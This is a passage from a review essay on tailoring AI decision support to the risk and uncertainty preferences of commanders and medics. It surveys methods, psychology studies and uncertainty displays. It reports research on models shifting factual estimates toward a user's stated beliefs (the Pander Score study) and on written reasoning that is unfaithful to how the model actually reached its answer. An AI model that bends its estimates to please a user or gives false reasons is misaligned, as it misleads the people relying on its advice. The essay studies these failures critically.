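The low column is more informative because unsteered GPT-4o already picked the high option 85.5 per cent of the time, so following a high target requires little change. *DecisionFlow* made GPT-4o considerably better at following low targets. However, the majority voting it was compared with took the most common answer from three runs, without the subtraction that Hu and colleagues used, the step that helped Mistral most on low targets. A fair test would run *DecisionFlow* and Hu and colleagues' full method on GPT-4o with the same scenarios.

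The benefit also depended on the model. For GPT-4o, average accuracy rose by 10 points over the best prompting method, but for Llama 3.1 8B it rose by only 0.4 points.

Mistakes in one step carry over into the next. In one case with a target of high continuing care, the model failed to record the most important fact, that the patient was already prepared for surgery. The filter's cut-off can also remove too much. Three considerations weighted 0.25 each would together outweigh one weighted 0.6, but the filter would drop all three. When three people checked 80 cases by hand, they found the most errors in the weighting and filtering step.

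Chen and colleagues stress gathering the facts well, but their results suggest that the later steps matter more. Average accuracy was 68.4 per cent when Qwen 2.5 7B handled every step. Using GPT-4o for only the later steps raised it to 76.5 per cent, and using GPT-4o to gather the facts as well added less than 3 percentage points.

*DecisionFlow* also did well at choosing crops and shares, but those tasks are scored on profit, so they test accuracy rather than the ability to follow a farmer's or an investor's own priorities.

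### Learning from past decisions

Case-based reasoning looks for similar past decisions. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios* (Rauch, Addison and colleagues, 2024) describes the version built for In the Moment. During preparation, the software stores past cases and an analysis of each decision. It simulates random possible futures to estimate the risks, applies rules of thumb, and estimates the probability of unobserved facts.

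For a new case, the software analyses each possible decision in the same way and retrieves the stored decisions most like it. It then estimates the option's attribute value by taking a weighted average of theirs. If the three closest matches to an option have risk tolerances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate for that option is 0.1 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.34. This is 0.16 away from a person whose risk tolerance is 0.5, so an option with an estimate of 0.55, which is only 0.05 away, would be a better match.

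Cohn and colleagues used both a language-model system and a case-based system in their triage studies. The case-based system indexes cases by decision-maker profile as well as by medical features. For example, a decision maker who is high in an attribute called Resolve might prefer to follow a plan through, while one who is low in it might prefer to switch plans as conditions change.

In the insurance study, the case-based system was about as accurate overall as GPT-4 and GPT-5. But it did better on the moderate person, and builders can set its target to any value without describing it in words. It needed 5,000 training examples, while the language models needed none. Few armies could assemble 5,000 comparable decisions about when to commit a reserve, and most of those would have to come from exercises.

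Labelled decisions can also train a language model directly. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares several ways of steering models that reason in writing before they answer, including prompting them and training them on human-written reasoning. The most effective was *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The method offers no gain without labelled data from the same kind of task. Repeating the experiments would take an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 hours on a high-end processor.

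A much simpler approach is to fit a small, readable model to one person's choices. For the bridge, researchers could show the battalion commander many pairs of plans with different chances of success and different losses, then use *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best predict her choices. Suppose the weights are 0.15 for each percentage point of success and −0.05 for each casualty. The frontal attack is 20 percentage points more likely to succeed and costs 40 more casualties, so its advantage is 20 × 0.15 − 40 × 0.05 = 1. The method converts this into a 73 per cent chance that she would choose it.

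The weights also show her priorities. Each percentage point is worth 3 casualties to her (0.15 ÷ 0.05), so the whole bridge is worth 300. If that figure seems too high to her, she can lower it and see which recommendations change, as in the software Keswani and colleagues propose.

Such a model can use only the considerations and the type of rule that its builders give it, so the one above would misrepresent a commander who decides by a threshold. Keswani and colleagues suggest interviewing people first to find out what kind of rule they use. They acknowledge the objection that one person can't supply enough data, and reply that builders should start with narrow tasks and ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

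The restriction can also be useful. A model with no input for a patient's nationality can't give nationality any weight, although builders would have to check that no other input, such as language, reveals it.

### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A model may make the same choice as its user and still give the wrong reason for it. Suppose it recommends treating the medic's own soldier first and cites his internal injuries, when the deciding factor was his unit. The medic would wrongly expect the advice to change if the enemy's injuries were worse. Keswani and colleagues cite work by Barez and colleagues, who found that language models' written reasoning is "frequently unfaithful" to the computation behind the answer.

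Prompting offers the least protection. Hu and colleagues found that writing the reasoning first generally improved the model's choices, so the text probably influences the choice, but it may not fully explain it. Voting adds another problem because the software shows an explanation chosen at random from the runs that picked the winning option. In the fairness example, B won largely because every low-fairness run chose A. The medic would see one of the two arguments for B, with no sign that three runs with the same message had favoured A. Reinforcement learning doesn't solve this if the reward depends only on the answer, since the model can then earn the reward whatever reasons it gives.

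Few-shot comparative regression lets anyone check the last step and confirm that the software picked B because 0.40 is less than 0.41. But the reasons for the scores still come from a language model, so the medic can't be sure why option A got 0.6 for quality of life.

*DecisionFlow* exposes more of the process, but a language model still carries it out. In one error, the model calculated scores of 1.26 for the first strategy and 1.17 for the second, then declared the second the best even though the higher score should have won. Ordinary code could make that final comparison reliably with very little computation.

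Case-based reasoning goes further because the software can show the medic the cases and weights it used. Rauch and colleagues contrast this with neural networks, which need an explanation after the fact. But the method needs thousands of labelled cases and a way to turn each new scene into features the software can compare. An explanation can also describe the software accurately without resembling the medic's own thinking, since she may never have averaged similar cases.

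The weights of a small fitted model are its whole decision process, so they explain it completely. However, builders have to do preparatory work for each kind of decision, and the model may be less accurate if they choose the wrong type of rule. Keswani and colleagues cite early work suggesting that accuracy doesn't always fall.

People can also test an explanation without seeing inside the model. They can change the fact it cites and see whether the recommendation changes. Or they can compare the model's probability estimates in one query with its recommendations in another, as Yamin and colleagues did. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly built on GPT-5-mini, had caught only 48 per cent of clear emergencies in an earlier study. GPT-5-mini's probability estimates were good enough to catch more without raising more false alarms. The service may not have been acting consistently on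 those estimates, though its undisclosed settings could also explain the gap. The stronger models' recommendations matched their own estimates more closely.

For command decisions, a sensible compromise is to have a language model extract the facts and a small fitted model weigh them. The staff can check the extracted losses and timings against their own reports, and the commander can read the weights. This works only when a few considerations determine the decision, as they do for the bridge. If the decision depends on something nobody thought to include, such as a village beside the crossing, the fitted model won't account for it, and the commander has to notice the omission herself.

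## How decision makers differ in their tolerance for uncertainty

The weights in a fitted model show how a commander trades losses against success, but not what she does when the estimates themselves are doubtful. She may avoid the plan with the poorest intelligence, commit on the first report, or keep asking for another. Tolerance for uncertainty is how readily someone can decide, or hold off deciding, while important facts are unknown. It covers at least four tendencies, some with opposite effects, though people often treat it as a single quality that explains all these habits.

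### Four tendencies

Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities. A risk-averse person will accept a somewhat worse average result to avoid a wide spread of outcomes. Suppose one plan will result in exactly 30 casualties, and another has an even chance of 10 or 50. Both average 30, and a risk-averse commander chooses the first. A long-running German household survey measures risk aversion with a single item, on which people rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

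Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. *Decision making under uncertainty, therapeutic inertia, and physicians’ risk preferences*, the plan for a study of Spanish neurologists, defines ambiguity aversion as a preference for known risks over unknown ones. The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You win a prize if you draw a red ball. Most people choose the first urn, and they choose it again when the prize is for a black ball. No single belief about the second urn can justify both choices, because that urn would have to contain fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones.

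A commander faces a similar choice between a surveyed track with a 30 per cent chance of being mined and an unsurveyed road. The staff's best guess for the road is also 30 per cent, but their estimates range from 10 to 50. An ambiguity-averse commander takes the track. She might still take it if its risk were 35 per cent, accepting a higher risk because it is known.

Need for closure is the desire for a firm answer and discomfort with an open question. On the Need for Closure Scale, people rate how much they agree that, for example, they feel relieved once they have made a decision. According to *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*, people with a high need for closure search for less information and fewer contradictions. This helps when a deadline is close, but it can make them miss something important. A commander with a high need for closure might decide from the first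 report that the armoured vehicles scattered across the valley are a feint, and stop looking. She might also reject every plan her staff offers, because that also settles the question.

Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski (2003), in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*, use this tendency to help explain why the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973 took Israel by surprise. The case fits the theory, but the researchers already knew that the intelligence had failed. To test the theory, they would need to look just as closely at analysts who made up their minds early and were right.

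Intolerance of uncertainty is distress at not knowing. The Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale includes an item about whether unforeseen events upset the person greatly. A distressed commander may wait too long, sending up one more drone in the hope of feeling sure. She may also decide early just to end the discomfort, which looks the same from the outside as a need for closure. The scales also overlap, since the Need for Closure Scale includes a statement about disliking unpredictable situations that would fit equally well on the Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale.

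### How decisions stall

Laurence Alison, Neil Shortland and their colleagues study police and military decisions in which every option looks bad. They call the failure to decide in time *decision inertia*. Power and Alison (2019), in *Decision inertia in critical incidents*, describe people who repeatedly assess the situation, produce options and compare them, even though no more useful information is coming. These people know that delay could make the incident worse, but they keep deliberating until they have lost the chance to act. Other papers from the group use the term more broadly, to include avoiding the choice altogether, or choosing and then failing to follow through.

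The group's SAFE-T model has the same three phases as Cohn and colleagues' account of a decision (assessment, planning and execution), and adds learning by the team. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place of Geopolitically Sensitive Threats* (Alison, Palasinski and colleagues, 2018) applies the model to ten well-known security incidents. In 2005, London police acted quickly on a poor assessment and shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for a terrorist. The CIA had time to look for confirmation before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, though the lack of a deadline could also have delayed the decision. In 1995, Russia mistook a Norwegian and American research rocket for a missile, but avoided a nuclear response by waiting until it had more evidence.

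These cases show that waiting can be a mistake or the best decision available. They illustrate the three stages but don't test the model, because the researchers chose famous incidents whose outcomes they knew. Shortland, Alison and Barrett-Pink argue that the same stages can help researchers study military decisions in the laboratory and in the field.

Each tendency might matter most at a different stage. Need for closure could cut the assessment short, aversion to risk or ambiguity could change which plan the commander forms, and distress could delay its execution. This hypothesis is reasonable, but circumstances can cause the same delays. *Decision inertia* (Alison, Power and colleagues, 2015) studied a two-day simulated disaster with 194 people from 14 agencies. When a decision had no deadline, involved several agencies and lacked an overall goal, the agencies communicated less with each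 other and looked for information they didn't need.

Fear of blame can have a similar effect. In counter-terrorism simulations that Alison, Palasinski and colleagues describe, officers often waited until the last minute to declare an incident critical. Software that learned from these delays could easily misclassify an officer's worry about an inquiry as a lasting dislike of uncertainty.

### Soldiers who differed in speed but not in choices

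*Avoidant authority* (Shortland, McCusker and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative study for anyone building a profile. The researchers gave 234 US Army soldiers eight audio scenarios with two decisions each. Each decision was between acting to improve the situation and holding back to avoid causing harm. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in the answers came from differences between soldiers and how much from differences between scenarios.

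| What varied | Due to the soldier | Due to the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Acting or holding back | 0% | 15.9% |
| Time taken to decide | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| How hard the decision felt | 23.3% | 3.1% |

Some soldiers were consistently slower than others, and some consistently found the decisions harder. But a soldier who acted in one scenario was no more likely than anyone else to act in the next. The soldiers' total scores for these choices averaged 7.5 out of 16, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If each choice had been a toss of the same slightly weighted coin, the standard deviation would have been 2.0. A questionnaire about avoiding decisions did not predict their choices either.

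This is a problem for the triage profiles, which depend on attributes being stable. A profile of willingness to act, built from these scenarios, would have recorded mostly noise. However, the scenarios covered different kinds of harm. A soldier might be consistently bold when civilians are in danger and cautious when only equipment is at stake, and the two habits could cancel out in the total. The result is therefore evidence against a general tendency to act or hold back, but it doesn't rule out narrower ones.

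### How strong the links are

Few studies of officers measure any of the four tendencies directly. Most measure maximisation (holding out for the best option), which isn't the same as disliking uncertainty, because a maximiser may be calm while she looks for something better.

Shortland, Thompson and Alison (2020), in *Police Perfection*, tested 96 senior British police officers on similar scenarios. Officers who scored higher on maximisation found the decisions harder (r = 0.25), but maximisation accounted for only about 6 per cent of the differences in how hard officers found them. It did not predict how fast the officers decided or whether they acted. Need for closure predicted none of the three in the sample as a whole.

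Among the 40 officers who had also served in the military, those with a higher need for closure took longer to assess the situation. Assessments averaged 26 seconds and took nearly six seconds longer for each standard deviation increase in need for closure. Theory predicts the opposite, so this may be a chance result in a small group. The paper also links need for closure to these officers' choices, but it is inconsistent about whether a high score means acting or avoiding action.

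*Military maximizers* (Shortland, Alison and Thompson, 2020) reports a different result. Among 287 military personnel, maximisers found decisions harder and also took longer to make them.

*‘Let’s be careful out there’* (Tejeiro, Alison and colleagues, 2023), a Spanish study mainly about the timing of decisions, gave 420 students at a police college three written scenarios in which they could act at once or wait for more information. In one, a young person had fallen into the sea during a storm, and the student had to decide whether to jump in. Experienced officers judged that waiting was always right, but 69 per cent of the answers were to jump straight away. Across the three scenarios, students acted too early in 68.7 per cent of cases and at the right time in 23.4 per cent.

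Maximisers tended to act later, but unlike maximisers in the British and military studies, they did not find the decisions harder. Students who gave the highest possible rating to protecting civilian lives acted earlier, which makes it harder to infer the four tendencies from behaviour. A student who jumps into the sea may have no trouble with uncertainty and may just care more about the person drowning than about the danger.

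The largest effect comes from medicine. *Decision-making in Multiple Sclerosis* covers 96 neurologists who chose treatments for patients in 20 written cases. Therapeutic inertia, which here means failing to step up treatment when new relapses and brain scans call for it, appeared in 86.4 per cent of neurologists with high ambiguity aversion and 63.5 per cent of the others. The odds of inertia were about 3.6 times as high in the first group, but this estimate is rough. Judging from the percentages, that group had only 22 neurologists, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to an odds ratio of about 13.

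These neurologists tended to do less when they were more averse to ambiguity, perhaps because they knew the current treatment's risks better than those of a new one. In emergency medicine, avoiding risk often means doing more. Lawton, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Are more experienced clinicians better able to tolerate uncertainty and manage risks?*, describe it as ordering extra tests and procedures. A trainee quoted in *The transition to clinical expert* considers it safest to admit a sick child "because you can always discharge them". A model that learned only that a user was cautious couldn't predict whether she would prefer to act or to leave things alone.

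The links are mostly weak and vary between samples. The decisions were hypothetical, and none of the studies followed commanders through a real operation. The studies give designers good reason to measure these tendencies, but they don't justify assuming what effects the tendencies will have.

### Whether the tendencies last

A National Academies report on army research says that people differ predictably in how they decide, and that these differences are probably tied to stable traits of personality and physiology. The soldiers' consistent differences in decision speed and difficulty give this some support, but their choices don't.

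Clinical research suggests that people become more comfortable with uncertainty as they gain experience. All nine studies reviewed in *Learning to navigate uncertainty in primary care* found this effect among doctors and students who spent time in general practice. In one, 594 trainee family doctors became less anxious about uncertainty and less worried about bad outcomes as their training went on. *How Do Paediatricians Manage Comfort with Uncertainty in Clinical Decision-Making* adds that the same person may respond differently in different situations. A trauma surgeon might be comfortable with an unclear wound but not with an unclear report of enemy movement, so a profile of her tolerance based on triage decisions might not predict how she would command a field hospital under threat.

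Even a brief exercise may shift people's choices. In *The Effect of a 3-Minute Mindfulness Intervention*, people who did a three-minute exercise became more inclined to act, but those among them who usually found decisions difficult became more likely to choose the avoidant option.

Rank had little effect in the study of US soldiers. Shortland and colleagues told participants that they were either a company commander or a battalion commander, which is the more senior post. The higher rank made decisions feel slightly harder, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but didn't change what the soldiers chose. In the military scenarios, an extra 10 points on a 100-point scale of felt power raised the odds of holding back by about 7 per cent. However, participants only imagined holding their rank for a few minutes, and real battalion commanders have years of experience that could change how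 they decide.

The British police study suggests that background matters. Shortland and colleagues found that officers with military experience spent about seven seconds longer assessing the situation, then decided almost six seconds faster. Military training may have taught them to decide this way, or the armed forces may attract people who already do. These officers had also served almost nine fewer years in the police on average, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

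### Decision style and the use of AI

How people handle decisions could also affect how they use an AI adviser. The largest study of this question, *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025), asked 810 volunteers to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, participants could answer alone, see ChatGPT's verdict, or see both its verdict and its explanation. The researchers made sure that four of the ten verdicts were wrong and warned participants that the AI could make mistakes.

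Vigilant decision makers search for information carefully, hypervigilant ones search frantically to relieve stress, and buckpassers leave decisions to others. One questionnaire item used to measure buckpassing reads "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me."

People who scored high on buckpassing looked at the AI's verdict 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those who scored low. The link weakened and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06) once the researchers accounted for age, education and similar factors. Buckpassers also reported relying on the AI more. Each extra point on the 12-point scale raised the odds of reporting greater reliance by 9 per cent, which compounds to about 68 per cent over six points. Buckpassers spent less time on the explanations, while vigilant people spent more.

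The three styles together explained only 0.6 per cent of the variation in whether people looked at a verdict. They made no significant difference to accuracy, so the study doesn't show that buckpassers accepted more bad advice. Hypervigilance, the style closest to distress at not knowing, had no detectable effect on looking at verdicts or on reliance. The task was much easier and less serious than triage. A medic who dislikes making decisions might rely on an AI far more when a patient could die, or might refuse to use it at all.

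Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, studied people who had to decide when to stop searching. Participants compared two options by revealing one piece of information at a time. Some had a chatbot that could summarise their notes. The 54 participants in the main experiment lost 3 points for each piece of information they revealed and earned 50 for choosing the better option.

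Among the 36 people who had the chatbot, those who described themselves as more rational decision makers tended to ask for more summaries (correlation 0.36). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.62. The researchers also tested ten personality traits and decision styles against several kinds of behaviour, so one or two links could easily have appeared by chance. In an earlier pilot, people with an avoidant style also used the chatbot more, but this link did not recur in the main experiment.

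Having the chatbot made a clearer difference than decision style did. People with it examined about nine more pieces of information than people without it. A designer who measures how long a commander searches while using an AI may therefore be measuring the tool's influence as well as the commander's habits.

The two studies also suggest that frequent use can have several causes. A buckpasser may consult an AI to avoid making a decision, and a methodical person may consult it to check her reasoning. The number of requests wouldn't distinguish the two, but the time they spend on the AI's explanations might.

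### What to measure

Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, treat risk tolerance and uncertainty tolerance as separate influences on how people work with AI. They suggest that the first affects whether people accept a recommendation and the second how comfortable they are with ambiguous output. They offer no data, but the separation is sensible, and a designer could take it further by measuring each of the four tendencies in its own way:

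- For risk aversion, offer plans with the same average losses but different spreads. If a commander would accept a certain 34 casualties to avoid an even chance of 10 or 50, she is giving up four casualties on average to avoid the gamble.
- For ambiguity aversion, compare a known risk with a range of estimates. If she prefers the surveyed track until its risk reaches 38 per cent, when the best guess for the road is 30, her aversion is worth 8 percentage points.
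- For need for closure, let her request further reports at a cost in time. Record when she stops, and whether she reconsiders if a later report contradicts her.
- For distress, ask her how uncomfortable the wait is, because her behaviour alone may not reveal it.

Judging whether a commander decides too early or too late requires a benchmark. Suppose the next report has a 20 per cent chance of changing the plan, and a change would prevent 30 casualties. The report would then prevent 0.2 × 30 = 6 casualties on average. If waiting for it would cause four casualties, the commander should wait, and if it would cause ten, she should decide now. Without an estimate of this kind, software can't distinguish an impatient commander from one who has correctly judged that time is running out.

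The designer should also calculate how much of the variation in each measure comes from differences between people, as Shortland and colleagues did with the soldiers. A measure for which that share is close to zero doesn't belong in a personal profile.

A single score for uncertainty tolerance would hide most of these differences. Suppose one commander scores 8 out of 10 for risk aversion and need for closure, and 2 for ambiguity aversion and distress, while another has the reverse scores. Both average 5, so a model given only the average would treat them identically. But the first will probably settle early on the plan with the narrowest spread of losses, even if the intelligence behind it is limited. The second will probably wait for better intelligence, then accept a gamble once she knows the odds.

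## Fitting recommendations and displays to that tolerance

Both commanders need the same answer to a factual question, such as how likely the enemy is to be holding a crossing. But they may need different recommendations, and they may want the model's uncertainty presented in different ways. Designers can fit the recommendation and the display to the user, but the probabilities should be the same for everyone who has the same information.

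### Why the probabilities should stay the same

A belief is an estimate of what is true or what will happen, while an attitude is how much weight a person gives to the possible outcomes. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous a situation is and still act differently. Researchers can measure beliefs and attitudes separately. In the three tasks of *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), people and language models first judged how risky a situation was and then decided what to do.

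Shading a probability to suit the user mixes the estimate of risk with the user's tolerance for it. Under the rule that Yamin and colleagues used, a medic who considers a missed emergency five times as bad as a needless trip should send any patient whose chance of an emergency is above about 17 per cent. A patient with a 12 per cent chance can stay. But if the model raises that figure to 20 per cent because the medic is cautious, she will send him, and her caution will have been counted twice. If the model inflates every patient's odds by the same factor, she will send everyone whose actual chance is above about 10 per cent, as though she considered a missed emergency nine times as bad as a needless trip.

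A shaded figure can also harm other decisions. Overstating the enemy's strength at a bridge may seem safe with a cautious commander, but it could persuade her to move troops there from a village the enemy is about to attack. Shading also makes the model harder to check. If its forecasts turn out too high, the staff can't tell whether it is overconfident or has raised its figures to suit an optimistic officer.

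Language models already do something like this when they shift their answers toward a user's beliefs. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models on 349 factual claims, using more than 11,000 prompts that expressed different degrees of belief. Other models then judged how strongly each prompt and each response supported the claim. The score is the slope of the response's support against the prompt's support, both in log-odds, multiplied by 100. When the belief expressed in the prompt shifts, a model with a score of 20 shifts its response about a fifth as far.

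In conversation, leading models scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19. For example, a model might tell an officer with no opinion that there is a 50 per cent chance a formation is a feint. If the commander sounded 90 per cent sure that it was, the model would answer 65 per cent with a score of 28, or 82 per cent with a score of 70. The claims weren't military, but every model did worse when given a task, and commanders often give models tasks instead of discussing claims with them.

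A simple precaution is to ask for the estimate in a separate query that contains the evidence but not the user's profile or opinion. The software can apply the profile afterwards.

The user's evidence does belong in that query. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile* imagines a soldier whose drone detects three men approaching and gives them a 59 per cent chance of being hostile. If the soldier knows that local fighters wear a particular style of clothing, and the software has not considered this, the estimate should change for everyone who relies on it, but it shouldn't change because he is nervous.

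### Weighing a spread of outcomes

Imagine two plans for resupplying an isolated unit. Plan A delivers 70 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Plan B delivers 80 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A common formula values each plan by subtracting a penalty for its spread:

value = mean − (r/2) × variance

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and r is the commander's aversion to risk. Plan A is worth 70 − 50r and plan B is worth 80 − 450r, so they are equal when r = 10 ÷ 400 = 0.025. The model should recommend B to a commander whose r is below 0.025 and A to one whose r is above it.

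| r | Value of plan A | Value of plan B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 80 | B |
| 0.01 | 69.5 | 75.5 | B |
| 0.025 | 68.75 | 68.75 | Either |
| 0.04 | 68 | 62 | A |

Both commanders see the same averages and spreads, and only the penalty differs. If they disagree about the plan, they can see that it is because one minds a poor delivery more than the other does.

These values are certainty equivalents, which *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) defines as the points at which someone is indifferent between a safe bet and a risky one. Here, a certainty equivalent is the smallest guaranteed delivery a commander would accept in place of the plan, and the staff can use it to measure r. If she would accept no less than a guaranteed 62 tonnes in place of plan B, her risk premium is the 18 tonnes she gives up on average, and her r is 2 × 18 ÷ 900 = 0.04.

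The value of r depends on the unit of measurement. An r of 0.025 for tonnes becomes 0.000025 for kilograms, and it would mean nothing for casualties. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* divides the risk premium by the spread of the bet, which allows comparisons between gambles with different stakes and units.

The formula also penalises unexpectedly large deliveries as much as small ones, which can lead to bad advice when the unit needs a minimum amount. If the unit can't hold out with less than 80 tonnes, and deliveries follow a bell curve, plan A has a 16 per cent chance of delivering enough and plan B has a 50 per cent chance, so even a very cautious commander should choose B. If 60 tonnes is enough, A is safer, with an 84 per cent chance compared with 75 per cent for B. The staff should therefore establish what the unit needs before they apply anyone's r.

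A model without a profile still has its own attitude to risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by an average return and a standard deviation. All twelve were risk averse, but the degree varied by developer. Reordering the options, or adding a third that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another, which matters most when two plans are nearly equal.

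Buchanan and Foster also retrained an open model to follow preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those levels. Because the researchers chose the levels themselves, the result doesn't show that a model can learn a real person's attitude to risk.

### Weighing a range of probabilities

Sometimes the staff can't give a single probability. One plan may have a 0.55 chance of success, while another's chance lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. A simple rule puts a weight w on the worst case and the rest on the best case, so the second plan is worth

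0.4w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.4w

This is more than 0.55 only if w is below 0.625. A commander with a w of 0.5 values the second plan at 0.6 and should choose it. One with a w of 0.75 values it at 0.5 and should choose the first.

The staff can calculate the commander's w from her earlier choice, in which she preferred the surveyed track until its risk reached 38 per cent. The estimates for the unsurveyed road ran from 10 to 50 per cent, so solving 50w + 10(1 − w) = 38 gives a w of 0.7. With that w, she would value the second plan at 0.52 and choose the first. However, someone wary of unknown roads may be less wary of unknown plans, so the staff should measure w with more than one kind of question.

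The ends of the range affect the recommendation as much as the weight does. If a careful analyst widens the range to 0.3 to 0.8, the switching point drops from 0.625 to 0.5. A commander with a w of 0.55 would then get the opposite recommendation, although neither the evidence nor her attitude has changed. To prevent this, analysts need a common standard for setting the range, such as making it wide enough to contain the true figure nine times out of ten.

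It is less clear that a model should cater to ambiguity aversion at all. A dislike of wide spreads is a preference about outcomes, but no single set of probabilities can justify the choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urns. The commander may also avoid vague estimates because her staff's guesses usually turn out to be too hopeful. That is evidence about the estimates, and the staff should lower the range for everyone. The weight w should cover only her remaining dislike of not knowing the odds. When she sees the effect of w, she may prefer a lower value.

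### How finely to show uncertainty

A model can give one confidence figure for a whole answer or separate figures for its parts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who had degrees but no medical jobs. Participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model, which was wrong on four of them. They could also open links or search the web.

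The researchers divided participants into four groups of 48. The first group saw no information about uncertainty. The second saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a number for each. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded in red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Answered correctly |
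|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

No display made people significantly more or less accurate. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, even though half its answers were wrong. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

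The diagram also reduced checking. People who saw it opened links for about 32 per cent of the questions and searched the web for 25 per cent, compared with 56 and 34 per cent for people who saw no display of uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without other sources. That would be an advantage if the figures were good, but people who checked less did not become more accurate.

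The figures were probably not very accurate, because they came from GPT-4o-mini and the researchers deliberately kept its typical overconfidence. Each display also calculated uncertainty in its own way and used its own graphics, so the groups differed in more than level of detail. The experiment is therefore better evidence about typical displays than about how much detail is best.

Shading each word by how predictable it was seems a particularly poor way to show uncertainty to a commander. A word may be unpredictable only because a synonym would have done as well. The commander needs to know how sure the model is, for example, that a ford is passable. It makes more sense to attach uncertainty to the few facts the recommendation depends on, and to list who could check each one and how long that would take.

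### Words, numbers and unknown factors

People can interpret the same probability differently. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that one soldier will read "59 percent hostile" as a coin toss and another as close to certain. It adds that many people treated Donald Trump's 30 per cent chance of winning the 2016 US election as no chance at all, yet a cancer patient with a 30 per cent chance of survival might think that chance well worth fighting for.

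Words such as "likely" are even less precise. It may help to give the number as a count and relate it to the action. Of 100 groups like the one the drone found, about 41 would not be hostile. The soldier's three options include sending the drone for a closer look and calling in a strike. That count gives ample reason for a closer look but leaves far too much doubt for a strike.

How a model phrases its doubt can also matter. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people's own answers more accurate and lowered their confidence in the model's answers. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on how people rated the model. In another study the paper reviews, people were more satisfied with plain advice than with hedged advice. The hedges in both studies appeared whether or not the answer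 was right, so neither study tested a model that hedged only when it had reason to.

People may also react differently to known and unknown sources of doubt. In an experiment reported by Stanford (2019), Americans trusted climate scientists' predictions more when the scientists were specific about the uncertainty, but this trust weakened when the scientists acknowledged that other, unknown factors could affect the outcome. If commanders react the same way, a display that gives a range will win more trust than one that also includes a warning that the range might be wrong. Designers would then be tempted to leave out the warning, which would hide the ambiguity that some commanders most want to know about.

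Some people like hearing about uncertainty more than others do. Ratcliff and Wicke (2022), in *How the public evaluates media representations of uncertain science*, showed Americans a news article that presented a genetic discovery as either certain or uncertain, and the difference had no main effect. According to Li and colleagues, this result averaged together two different reactions. Readers who wanted to hear about uncertainty trusted the scientists more when the article disclosed it, while readers who didn't want to hear about it found the story less credible when an outside scientist raised the doubt.

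Li and colleagues treat whether a personal assistant expresses or hides uncertainty as a setting. When four language models had no information about the user, they chose to express uncertainty in 85 to 100 per cent of cases. The researchers expect people with a high need for closure to prefer assistants that hide uncertainty, but they haven't tested this. Their users were simulated characters based on two television comedies.

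The benchmark covers 14 such settings, including how long replies should be and when to ask for approval. After 99 sessions with a user, models with different memory systems chose the user's preferred setting 50 to 59 per cent of the time; random choice would have scored 45 per cent. Models that were told the preference chose correctly 99 per cent of the time. The most successful memory system also tended to apply work preferences to personal life and vice versa. Letting a commander choose her own display for each kind of task is therefore safer than having the model infer it from her reactions.

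### When the model declines to answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied how people react when a model refuses because it doesn't know. They showed each of 599 people in the United States 18 questions with prepared responses, on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some participants saw no refusals, and others saw two or four. The refusals gave no reason or a brief one, either that the model had found too little information or that the information conflicted. Half of the remaining answers were true and half false.

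People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals, with false answers in between, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91, on a scale from 1 to 5, among people who saw only two refusals. Among those who saw four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been due to chance.

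Need for closure had little effect on how much people preferred definite answers to refusals. The preference was about 1.9 points for both high scorers (one standard deviation above average) and low scorers. But high scorers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points better overall than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, rating the true ones 0.72 points more accurate, compared with 0.93 for low scorers.

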